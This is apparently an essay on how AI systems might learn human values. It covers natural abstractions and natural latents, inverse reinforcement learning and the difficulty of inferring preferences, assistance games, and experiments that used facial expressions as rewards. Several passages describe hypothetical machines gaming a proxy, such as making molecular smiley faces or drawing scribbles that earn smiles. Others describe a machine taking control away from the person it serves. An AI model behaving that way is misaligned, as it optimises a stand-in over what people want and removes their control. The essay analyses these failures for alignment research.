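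Any system that predicts people well needs some information about where they draw the boundaries of these categories, because it has to predict what they will say about life support. In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) considers an extreme case, a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would contain all the information about their values, just as their bodies do. But its designers would not know which part of it to point to if they wanted to make those values a machine's goal.

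Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest contains trees but has no labels for them. Yet neural networks trained to predict data often have one neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees. Wentworth thought there was perhaps a 70% chance that a broad class of such systems would develop a similarly simple representation of human values. Further training on examples of what people want might then lead the system to use that representation, because doing so would be an easy way to score well. He gave this second step a 10–20% chance if the first succeeded, and the whole approach about a 10% chance of working in the short term.

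His estimate is low because the labels have to be good enough to point towards what people value, but too noisy for the system to work out exactly how people produced them. Wentworth admitted that such labels may not exist. A commenter added that a system that predicts people well will also represent what people say about values, and that this will fit the labels better than the values themselves. With smiles, for example, "whatever the raters would call a smile" fits every label, including those the raters got wrong when a realistic sculpture fooled them. Wentworth agreed, and said this was why he expected the route to fail. Language models have since become good at predicting many human moral judgements, which makes his first step more plausible but does not settle whether the second would work.

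### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's explanation for the tree neurons is the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction here is a short summary of something complicated that keeps what is useful for prediction. He told AXRP that the hypothesis has three parts:

1. Many different kinds of mind in our world will arrive at roughly the same abstractions.
2. These are mostly the abstractions that humans use.
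3. They consist of the information about a thing that still matters far away from it.

Someone looking at a tree from across a field can learn that it is a tree and roughly how tall it is, but not where each of its molecules is, because the movement of the air wipes out that information on the way. A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers are enough to give its position and orientation. Any system with limited memory that needs to make predictions at a distance has good reason to use summaries like these.

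If the hypothesis is correct, a machine will already favour roughly the same concepts as its trainer. It will then have to search only a set much smaller than the full 2^(2^65,536) concepts for the one its trainer meant.

The hypothesis does not require sharp boundaries. When Filan asked whether whales were fish, Wentworth replied that a whale lies near the edge of the fish cluster and also belongs with the mammals. Questions about typical fish can have definite answers even when no line separates fish from everything else. This is enough for conversation, but it doesn't settle Yudkowsky's question. A machine that makes as many "smiles" as it can will make whatever counts as a smile and is easiest to produce, which may be far from a typical smile. Two minds could agree perfectly about ordinary smiles and still give the machine different instructions about tiny sculptures.

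Wentworth also distinguishes between human values and the things they are about. People care about trousers, windows and trees much more than about fluctuations in quantum fields. In a later comment, he gave at least an 85% chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but he was less sure that human values themselves are. A machine might therefore represent every object in a moral dispute accurately and still fail to predict which outcome people would prefer.

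### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turn part of this idea into a theorem. A latent is a quantity, such as the bias of a die, that is not observed directly but that a model uses to explain observations. Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latents. To be sure that someone who knows Bob's latent could work out hers, Alice needs her latent, written Λ, to meet two conditions.

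The first is mediation. Once Alice knows Λ, learning X₁ tells her nothing more about X₂:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy. Either part alone is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Either of two well-separated regions gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, and once it is known, the molecules in one region provide almost no further information about the molecules in the other.

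The proof is short. Bob's latent must also satisfy mediation, so it contains all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. Alice's latent is part of that shared information because either part reveals it, so Bob's latent must determine hers. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent. For Alice's guarantee to cover those choices, her latent must follow from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

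The theorem still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of someone who flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two results nearly always match, unless the coin is close to fair. On average, knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result, compared with one bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves no more than about 0.12 bits.

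The guarantee applies to human values only if the relevant concepts are natural latents, and Wentworth and Lorell state that a natural latent does not always exist. The guarantee also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions and divide the world into the same two parts.

"Alive" shows how a concept might stop qualifying. Let X₁ be whether a body goes on breathing for weeks and X₂ whether it ever responds to anyone. In ancient Greece, an observer could almost always have used either observation to tell whether the person was alive, so redundancy nearly held. Modern hospitals can keep an unresponsive body breathing for years, and then the two observations suggest different answers. A machine with powerful technology could do the same to other concepts by making things with only some of the usual signs, such as molecular smiley faces, which have the shape of a smile but no person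 behind it.

*Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) separates the hypothesis that many systems learn similar abstractions from the hypothesis that a particular piece of mathematics describes them. The distinction is useful because the theorem mainly supports the mathematics. How often real networks form the same concepts as people is an empirical question, and the existing evidence is hard to interpret because most current networks learn from photographs, text and code that people made. This shared data could explain why they resemble each other and us. *Abstractions are not Natural* and an earlier post also object that the best summary depends on the observer. Pressure, volume and temperature summarise a gas well for creatures with our senses and instruments, but perhaps not for every observer.

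In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis and expects AI systems to use concepts alien to humans "in the places which matter". Yudkowsky accepted part of the hypothesis in his reply and offered "easy to understand" as a concept that an AI might not share. Wentworth answered a year and a half later that of course an AI would not use that concept internally as people do, and that he had at first wondered why it would matter. They seem to disagree more about which concepts an AI needs to share with people before it is safe than about concepts such as trees.

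### Whether values may decide a boundary

Zack Davis, who writes about the philosophy of language, argued in 2021 that even if some boundaries depend on values, people aren't free to draw them wherever they like. He judges a category by how well it helps people make predictions. Suppose someone has to guess a number chosen at random from 1 to 8. The best guess is 4.5, with an average squared error of 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even reduces the error only to 5, while learning whether it is in the lower or upper half reduces it to 1.25, although both leave four possibilities.

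The lower and upper halves are therefore better categories for anyone who cares about the size of the number, but someone who has bet on an even number should prefer odd and even. In Davis's view, values can determine what a person wants to predict, and the facts then determine which categories are best. A chemist who had never encountered a human would have little reason to group hemlock with cyanide, but the group makes sense to anyone who wants to predict human health. A vet needs a different list, because the theobromine in chocolate is safe for people in normal amounts but can kill a dog.

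Davis is suspicious of people who prefer a category that predicts worse. He imagines a factory that pays its supplier $2 for every blegg and $1 for every "rube", a red cube. The engineer who programs the sorting machine also owns part of the supplier, and widens the definition of "blegg" to include some rubes. By Davis's measure, this roughly triples the error that remains once the factory knows an object's category. The engineer profits because the factory makes worse predictions, and Davis calls this deception.

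One commenter offered a counterexample. Suppose somebody invents a "neural fireplace" that makes everyone in the house hallucinate a fire. If most people like it as much as a real one, they may ask their architects for "a fireplace" and mean either kind. The category mixes two very different devices, yet nobody is deceiving anyone. Davis replied that the devices belong together for people who care only about the experience, but not for people who also want heat and light. He objected only to calling the neural device a fireplace for an unrelated reason, such as sparing the feelings of the company's chief executive. The commenter answered that customers might sincerely want to please the chief executive, and then this too would be a feature they cared about. That seems a fair reply, and it shows how hard it is to say in advance which values may count.

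Davis's criticism makes Yudkowsky's idea more precise but does not refute it. Davis notes that a machine that detects curves may group molecular smiley faces with human smiles, although the two are very different by the standards of human morality. The machine would still have to learn which differences matter to people, and Davis accepts that these differences may be complicated and that an agent with other values would have no reason to pick them out. But if he is right, a machine that did learn what people want from smiles could work out many borderline cases from the facts, without a separate label for each.

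### Complicated boundaries and undecided ones

Yudkowsky's examples support two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that a category's boundary can be complicated. People would agree about a new case if they saw it, but a machine could not predict their answer from a short rule or a small set of examples. Molecular smiley faces are such a case, and Hibbard was right that hardly anyone would hesitate over them. The second claim is that the boundary can be undetermined, so that some cases have no answer until people decide on one. Schiavo's may be such a case, since people who knew the medical facts still disagreed about what those facts meant.

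If a boundary is only complicated, a good enough model of people contains the answer, and the difficulty is getting the machine to use it. Better data and shared abstractions would help. If the boundary is undetermined, the model can predict what people would decide under a particular procedure, such as a jury trial or a year of public debate. Different procedures might produce different answers, and choosing between them also requires a value judgment.

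Yudkowsky does not clearly choose between the two claims. In the post on unnatural categories, he writes that moral argument changes people's values by clarifying them, which suggests that some answers do not exist before the argument takes place. But in *Magical Categories* he allows that the correct classification may depend on an idealised process of moral judgement, which might produce an answer for every case.

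Happiness probably involves both. Few people would say that a restaurant had satisfied its customers by gassing them, and a machine could learn this from what people already say and do. But people disagree about whether someone who freely chose a lifetime of electrode stimulation would be truly happy, and asking more people would measure that disagreement, not resolve it.

Yudkowsky mentions a cautious policy of avoiding undecided cases where possible and treating anyone who might be a person as a person. A machine that only maximises a learned score would not follow this policy.

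## Inferring what people want from what they choose

Unnatural categories cause trouble mainly in unfamiliar cases, such as molecular smiley faces. A machine that learns from people's choices can fail to work out what they want even in a familiar case, such as whether someone wants cake.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the formal problem of inverse reinforcement learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In their version, the learner knows which actions are available in each situation and where each action tends to lead. It observes what a person does, assumes that this is the best way to earn some reward, and has to work out what the reward is. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review that connects this research with economics, Ng and Russell intended the method for modelling how animals and people learn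 and for building agents that can perform a particular task well.

Suppose a commuter always drives to work along the coast. A reward for arriving early would explain this if the coast road is the fastest, but so would a reward for sea views. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because it makes every route equally good. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They proposed choosing rewards under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This rules out the zero reward, but they offered it only as a reasonable rule of thumb.

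Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward does not change which route is best. The best route also stays the same if the commuter gains 10 for entering a village and loses 10 for leaving it, as long as rewards count the same whenever they arrive. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour alone can never rule out this second kind of adjustment, which researchers call potential shaping.

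A learner makes a more serious mistake when it ignores what the commuter believes. If the commuter avoids a bridge because they wrongly think it is closed, the learner will conclude that they dislike the bridge. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel, warns that a learned reward can mix beliefs and constraints with preferences.

### Cake on three days in ten

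To infer a reward, a machine needs some assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) considered what happens if the machine has to learn this too. They call this process a planner. It takes a reward function and produces a policy, which describes what the person would do in every situation. The planner contains all of the person's skill, mistakes and biases. The machine can observe the policy, but not the planner or the reward.

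A person who eats cake on 3 days in 10 shows why this matters. Suppose they choose by a logistic rule, the same kind of formula that connects a reward model's scores to people's comparisons:

P(cake) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × g))

Here g is the gap between the reward for eating cake and the reward for going without. The precision, β, measures how reliably the person picks the option they value more. At a precision of 0 they choose at random, and at a very high precision they almost never make a mistake. Solving for the gap gives

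g = ln(0.3 / 0.7) / β ≈ −0.85 / β

| How the person chooses | Gap | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| With precision 1 | −0.85 | To go without, though they sometimes slip |
| With precision 10 | −0.085 | To go without, but only slightly |
| With precision −1, so that they tend to choose what they like less | +0.85 | Cake |
| From habit, whatever the reward | Any number, including 0 | Unknown, and perhaps nothing |

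Modelling the habit requires a different planner, one that picks cake 30% of the time whatever the reward is, because setting the precision to 0 would give 50%. The data are the same in every row, so ten years of observation would improve the estimate of the 30% but would not help anyone choose between the rows. Yet a machine meant to help this person should hide the cake if the first row is correct and buy more of it if the third is.

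The first two rows differ less than they seem to. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) points out that assuming the wrong precision only rescales the reward, because behaviour depends on the product of the two. If the machine makes the same error about all of a person's choices, it still ranks their options correctly. It goes wrong when precision varies from one choice to another. For example, if someone chooses snacks carelessly and houses carefully, a machine that assumes equal care will underestimate how much snacks matter to them.

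Changing the situation does not rule out the third row either. A person who eats less cake when its price goes up presumably wants to keep their money, but someone who enjoyed spending money and tended to choose what they liked less would do the same.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be the right one

Most people would dismiss that last explanation as absurd. Scientists often reject such explanations using Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest account that fits the facts. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the rule fails here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. They also make the machine's job as easy as possible by giving it the person's exact policy, so that it can already predict every choice the person would make.

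Any reward function at all fits this policy if it comes with a suitable planner. Three pairs do so in an especially empty way, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

1. The planner ignores the reward and simply produces the policy. The reward is zero everywhere.
2. The planner takes whichever action pays most at that moment. The reward is 1 for whatever the person would in fact do and 0 for anything else.
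3. The planner takes whichever action pays least at that moment. The reward is −1 for whatever the person would in fact do and 0 for anything else.

The cake eater who acts from habit is an example of the first pair. In the second, the person wants cake on exactly the days they eat it and never makes a mistake.

These pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. Suppose the shortest program for the intended pair, the one people would consider correct, is a million bits long. One more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, makes the program produce the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. If these additions take 100 bits in total, no degenerate pair needs more than 1,000,100 bits, so the intended pair can be at most 100 bits simpler.

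Reversing both the reward and the planner in the intended pair leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. For example, someone who wants to be healthy and pursues this imperfectly behaves just like someone who wants to be ill and whose planner reverses every reward before acting on it. The second description is only slightly longer, since it adds two minus signs, but a machine that adopted it would work against everything the person wanted.

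The argument so far is a proof if the programming language can express these conversions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the intended pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. The intended pair has to specify how far people depart from their own interests in every situation. For example, experimenters have changed what people will pay for goods by drawing attention to the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes the prices people would pay, but not which part of each price is a mistake.

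This conjecture is less certain than the proof. If people really do pursue goals and make characteristic errors, the intended pair could be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate human behaviour. Occam's razor would then favour it, but not by much. Under a standard rule that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit, a mirror image three bits longer would still be one eighth as likely as the intended pair. That is a large risk when the machine might do the opposite of what people want.

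Armstrong notes in *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* that no data can change the relative probability of two theories that always make the same predictions. In physics, such theories are equally useful, and nobody has to choose between them. But when two accounts of a person's preferences predict the same behaviour, the choice matters, because a machine will act on one of them.

This problem differs from the problem of unnatural categories. Trainers can settle how to classify a molecular smiley face by labelling one, if they think of it. In the cake example, everyone agrees on what counts as eating the cake and the machine predicts the person's behaviour perfectly, but its predictions still don't show whether the person wants the cake. But the two problems may overlap. People call it a preference when someone pays more for better chocolate and a mistake when someone pays more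 because of an arbitrary number. If that judgement depends partly on what the people making it think is worth wanting, "mistake" is also an unnatural category.

### How errors about people carry over to the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann did not conclude that the task was hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. A machine could use such assumptions too. Its assumptions would never be exactly right, so researchers need to know how accurate they have to be.

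In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the Oxford computer scientists Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate study this problem mathematically for the standard models of behaviour, including perfect choice and noisy choice of the kind in the cake example. If the noisy model is correct, a machine using it can learn how the person ranks every possible course of behaviour in the environment where it observed them, but the reward it infers may still lead to bad behaviour in a different environment. The noisy model also tolerates several kinds of error, whereas the model of perfect choice tolerates none.

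None of the standard models tolerates even a small error about the discount rate, which is how much less a person values a reward because it comes later. Suppose the commuter values a reward one step away at 0.90 of what it would be worth now. The learned reward could include a bonus of 900 for entering the village on the coast road and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. These cancel, since 0.90 × 1,000 = 900, so they don't affect the commuter's behaviour. But at a rate of 0.89 the penalty counts for only 890, and a machine that uses this rate gains 10 every time it drives in and out of the village. The bonus and penalty could be any size, so a smaller error in the rate can do just as much damage.

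Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank all behaviour alike. They prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a difference below 0.5, which they consider very large. Programmers often choose this rate fairly arbitrarily, and people do not seem to have a constant rate.

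These results describe the worst case. A learner that favours small, simple rewards is unlikely to infer huge rewards for entering villages. For a related theorem, about small errors in the observed behaviour, Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof uses only rewards very close to zero, which are unlikely in practice. Their other paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), includes the summary that very mild errors "can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function". That summary therefore describes what is possible, not what usually happens.

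Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied less extreme cases by simulating people with various biases in small worlds, some with only ten situations and two actions. When the machine inferring what these people wanted treated their systematic biases as random errors, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. It did better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

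They also found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a perfectly rational one, if the machine models the bias correctly. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned far ahead behaved the same way whether or not they liked speed. A short-sighted driver who liked speed began to overtake, which revealed the preference. The researchers had to simulate the people because nobody has independent access to a real person's reward function to check the answer against.

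Two papers from 2026 suggest how much the learned reward depends on assumptions about how people choose. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that if a person acts as though they had a reward close to their true one in every environment, the learned reward carries over to new environments about as well as the person's own behaviour does. This assumption excludes someone who loves cake but avoids it. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* finds that if the people who compare answers differ in how they pay attention, the formula used in RLHF can give the wrong reward even with unlimited data and no optimisation pressure.

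### Using what psychologists know about mistakes

Better assumptions can come from psychology. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. It models temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. Suppose a reward d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Then $100 today beats $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days only $3.23, so the person plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

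In one example, a person ate at a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoided passing a doughnut shop. A model that did not account for temptation inferred that the person preferred doughnuts. The model that did account for it gave a 59% probability that they preferred the café, and 54% of the 50 people who saw the same three trips agreed, though the 7-point margin of error includes an even split. Agreement with human judges also shows only that the model's assumptions match theirs, because the person was imaginary and had no true preference to find.

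Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a machine that attributed the late nights spent writing to temptation might infer that the student enjoyed them, and delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

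Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. In one version, the machine learned simulated people's typical mistakes from tasks with known rewards, then used them to infer those people's rewards in other tasks. In another, it assumed that people acted almost perfectly. Both versions avoid the obvious degenerate answers. Learning the planner worked better than relying on a wrong assumption about it, but the neural network used to approximate the planner was so inexact that its errors far outweighed this gain.

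Some people make mistakes because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before settling on thrillers. If a machine assumes only that the person's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, it can learn which option is best, but the paper proves that no method can reliably learn how much better that option is than the others. The machine can learn this too if it makes the stronger assumption that the person chooses noisily, using estimates that approach the truth.

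A machine could also test people rather than just watch them. If an app works half the time but a user perceives 40% of its failures as successes, it seems to them to work 70% of the time. They therefore behave exactly like an unbiased user whose app does work 70% of the time. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that no observer can distinguish two such users by their actions alone. If the user has confirmation bias, which makes them discount failures more as they become more confident, the machine can make the app fail repeatedly and see whether they carry on after an unbiased user would have given up. The test may not work if the bias is fixed, and it requires deliberately giving people bad results.

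### Asking people what they want

The simplest test is to ask the person. If they say after each slice of cake that they wish they hadn't eaten it, the explanation that they like cake looks much less likely. Evans and colleagues mention people who smoke every day and wish they could stop. A machine that used only their behaviour as evidence could predict their smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

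Talking is also behaviour, however. A policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense covers what a person would say as well as what they would eat, so the mirror-image planner can produce the same words. What people say helps only if the machine assumes that they usually try to tell the truth about what they want. This assumption is far more plausible than any exact value of the precision, but it is not always true. Someone who loves cake may express regret because their friends expect it. Using facial reactions as evidence requires a similar assumption.

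Another possible way to infer what a person wants is to look at how their brain reaches a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong hand at poker and stays in the game against Bob. She may think that her cards are better and want his money. Or she may judge from his confidence that he has the better hand, and want him to win because she hopes to seduce him. She stays in the game either way, but her reasoning is different. Someone who could read that reasoning in her brain could tell what she wanted, if they knew which parts represented the cards and which represented Bob.

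### Assistance games

A machine that is unsure what someone wants could account for that uncertainty when it acts. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share a reward function, but only the person knows what it is. The machine starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work on "hidden-goal" problems and to a 2016 paper that called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

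Suppose a person is about to eat cake, and the machine assigns an 80% probability to their wanting to avoid it (a gap of −0.85) and a 20% probability to their wanting it (a gap of +0.85). Hiding the cake is worth 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.51 on average. Asking first, and hiding the cake only if they want to avoid it, is worth 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68. The machine should therefore ask unless the question would annoy the person by more than the difference of 0.17. If the machine were already certain what the person wanted, it would gain nothing by asking.

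This calculation assumes that the person answers truthfully. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that what a machine learns from an action depends on the person's whole policy, meaning what they would have done if they had wanted something else. An assistance game therefore still needs a model of how people behave. If two explanations predict the same actions and answers, the machine's odds between them never change. Its uncertainty can make it more careful, but only while it gives the right explanation a reasonable probability. Armstrong and Mindermann add that a machine serving an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person.

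Assistance games are also hard to solve. Earlier experiments used about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* worked with about 10^400. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient methods with guaranteed performance for games that repeat many times. In the long run, the person and the assistant together earn at least about 63% of the reward that the best joint plan would have earned. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a higher share is computationally intractable. The guarantee requires the person to follow an algorithm designed for them, which few people would do in everyday life.

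## Experiments that used smiles and other expressions as a reward

A machine that infers what people want from their facial expressions needs assumptions about how feelings turn into expressions. Several research groups have made such assumptions, trained a system on people's reactions, and checked whether it got better at its task.

### Sketches that made people smile

In *Learning via social awareness* (2018), Jaques, McCleary and colleagues tried a small version of what Hibbard had proposed in 2001. They wanted AI systems to learn from the reactions people give anyway, without button presses or ratings. They also expected this to make the systems safer, since a system motivated by the satisfaction people express would be "less likely to take actions against human interest".

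They worked with Sketch RNN, a neural network trained on a large collection of people's doodles to draw things such as cats, crabs and rhinoceroses. Each drawing starts from a list of 128 numbers, and changing the numbers changes the drawing. Some lists produce a recognisable animal and others a scribble.

The researchers first needed to know which expressions meant that someone liked a sketch. In a pilot study with seven people and 30 sketches, a webcam recorded the viewers' faces, a program scored their expressions, and the viewers rated the sketches. Ratings rose with contentment (a correlation of 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match) and amusement (0.55), and fell with concentration (−0.58) and sadness (−0.41). These correlations are fairly strong, but seven people are too few to measure them precisely.

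The main experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers recorded the faces of 28 people as they looked at 334 sketches. They measured each expression against that person's own average, because people's faces differ at rest.
2. A network learned to predict these expressions from the 128 numbers behind each sketch.
3. Another network learned to adjust random lists of numbers so that predicted amusement and contentment went up and predicted concentration and sadness went down.

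The predictor in the second step is a reward model trained on faces instead of comparisons. The researchers trained it once and did not update it as the drawings changed.

They then compared the tuned version with the original in two tests, without telling viewers which version had made each sketch. In the first, 76 people looked at 536 sketches. All the expressions moved in the intended direction, but only the changes in amusement and sadness were statistically significant. In the second, 79 people chose between pairs of sketches, preferring the tuned version 2,843 times and the original 1,770 times (62% to 38%). The second test is more important because it gives separate evidence that people liked the drawings, whereas more smiles would show only that the proxy had improved.

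The tuned version drew rhinoceroses that looked more like rhinoceroses, but it is harder to tell whether its cats improved. It appears to have learned that people smile more at cats with whiskers and larger, smiling faces. These cats may be better drawings, or people may just be smiling back at a smiling face. The preference totals combine all the kinds of sketch, so they don't show which explanation is right.

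The viewers' expressions were also noisy evidence. Viewers smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings and at their own image on the screen, and one beamed at a scribble. They also showed more sadness as they saw more sketches. The method probably still worked because most of these reactions had little to do with which sketch was on the screen. Someone who smiles at their own face will do so during good and bad sketches alike, which makes the two harder to tell apart but doesn't favour the bad ones. Smiles at scribbles are more worrying, because the system could get more smiles by drawing more scribbles.

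### Watching a taxi earn money

Jaques and colleagues chose which expressions to reward after a pilot study. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, instead trained a network to interpret facial expressions, using cases where they already knew what the person wanted.

Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. Each person started with $12 in poker chips and spent $4 to lease the taxi for each of three sessions. The taxi earned them $6 for every passenger it picked up, and cost them $1 for every roadblock and $5 for every parked car it hit, so they knew which outcomes were good or bad for them. At the end they exchanged their chips for a gift card. The researchers told them that their reactions were being recorded for research, but not that a machine would learn from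 them. The taxi switched at random between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so people had both gains and losses to react to.

The six authors first tried to read the faces themselves. They watched each participant's face beside a version of the game that disguised the objects, then ranked the three types of object by reward. They scored each ranking with Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation. The score is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by three, the total number of pairs. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one −1, and guessing averages 0.

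The authors averaged 0.21, which means they put about 60% of the pairs in the right order. This isn't clearly better than guessing. Their individual scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.57. The highest score suggests that the faces did contain information about the right order, but most of the authors could not reliably find it, even though they had designed the task.

The network that replaced them is called a reaction mapping. Existing software measures facial muscle movements and head position in each frame of video, and the researchers use these to calculate nodding and head shaking. The mapping takes these measurements from around the time of an event and gives a probability for each of the three rewards. The researchers combine its predictions over a whole session to find the most probable ranking of the objects. On sessions kept out of training, the mapping ranked the objects significantly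 better than chance. It receives no information about the game, so it can also interpret reactions to other tasks.

Smiles were common but nearly useless for telling good events from bad ones, whereas frowns tended to go with bad events and nods with good ones. Cui and colleagues point out that this contradicts several earlier studies, which assumed that a smile always means approval. It also differs from the sketch experiment, where smiles were a fairly good guide to what people liked. Even the more useful reactions revealed little about how much people minded something, because the reactions to losing $1 and losing $5 looked very similar.

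In a live test, ten new people watched the taxi while it used their reactions to update its estimate of the rewards and drove accordingly. It earned more than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, the ranking it rated most probable at the end led to the best behaviour, but it gave such a ranking a high probability in only three.

The researchers also applied the mapping to a robot arm that was supposed to put aluminium cans in a recycling bin. The robot received a reward of 2 for a can and −1 for anything else. Fourteen of the original participants each watched seven of its eight programmed movements. The mapping, which had been trained only on reactions to the taxi, scored how positive their faces looked. Averaged over the participants, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with the robot's actual rewards. Averaging probably helped a lot, because it cancels out some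 of the differences between individual faces.

The payments gave observers a reason to want what the task rewarded, so the researchers had correct answers for training and testing the mapping. No such answers exist for most of what people want. The experiment therefore shows that faces reveal something about events whose value to the observer is already known, but not that a machine could discover from faces what people value when nobody knows beforehand.

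The live test comes a little closer to that situation. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the observers were unpaid friends of the researchers, watching at home. Cui and colleagues suspect the lack of payment made the results worse. They also trained networks to predict from faces whether each of the taxi's actions was the best available, but these did no better than always guessing the average.

### Drivers' smiles as a reason to explore

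In the third experiment, *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) tested whether a reward based on smiles would help a machine explore. They drew on research that links positive feelings to curiosity in people, so smiles were a proxy for those feelings rather than for approval.

Five experienced drivers steered a simulated car through a large maze for about 11 minutes each while a webcam recorded their faces. One network learned to predict from the view ahead how likely the driver was to be smiling. Another learned to steer by imitating a human driver. At each moment the car chose among five steering angles by adding the imitation network's score for each angle to six times the smile score for the view in that direction.

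They compared this with several other ways of steering, including one that replaced the smile score with a prediction of the body's fight-or-flight response. They tested each method for a total of 2,000 seconds of driving, restarting at a random place after every crash.

| How the car steered | Average seconds before a crash | Average area covered (m²) | Area per second (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 7.6 | 108 | 14.2 |
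| Imitation only | 52.9 | 727 | 13.8 |
| Imitation and predicted smiles | 79.8 | 1,059 | 13.3 |
| Imitation and predicted fight-or-flight response | 87.6 | 953 | 10.9 |

With the smile score, the car drove 51% longer before crashing and covered 46% more area than with imitation alone. It covered slightly less area per second, so all of the gain in area came from crashing less often. Area per second understates the result, though, because a car that drives for longer has more chances to go back over ground it has already covered. The car that used the fight-or-flight response drove longest but covered much less area per second.

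The researchers also used the pictures the car took as it drove to train networks for other tasks, such as labelling the parts of a scene. On that task, a network trained on pictures from the smile-guided car needed about half as many drives to reach a given level of error as one trained on pictures from the imitation-only car.

The researchers chose the weight of six by running the coverage experiment with a range of weights and keeping the one that worked best. For the fight-or-flight response, the best weight was two. Choosing the weight this way may make the final results look slightly too good, because they come from the same kind of test. It also keeps the car from relying on the proxy so heavily that it covers less ground. But this safeguard requires measuring the true goal, and area covered is much easier to measure than whether a person is happy.

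### What a smile shows

Other people also smile when things go badly, as the people watching the taxi did. In *Acted vs. natural frustration and delight*, Hoque and Picard (2011) asked 15 office workers to describe a frustrating experience and to show their frustration. About 90% did not smile. Hoque and Picard then gave 27 graduate students a web form designed to be infuriating. It rejected the date for being in the wrong format, though the right format had not been given. It displayed a false claim that 94.5% of people had finished in under two minutes. It then rejected every answer to a series of nearly unreadable CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. When the students had to explain to a camera why they had been so slow, about 90% smiled, although they were alone in the room and said that they were very frustrated.

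Hoque and Picard suggest that the students smiled to be polite or to help themselves cope. People also smile to hide a bad feeling, according to *Methodological Variations to Explore Conflicting Results in the Existing Literature*. They can behave socially even when they are alone. In an older experiment, people smiled as much at a pleasant video when they believed their friends were watching it in another room as when the friends were sitting beside them.

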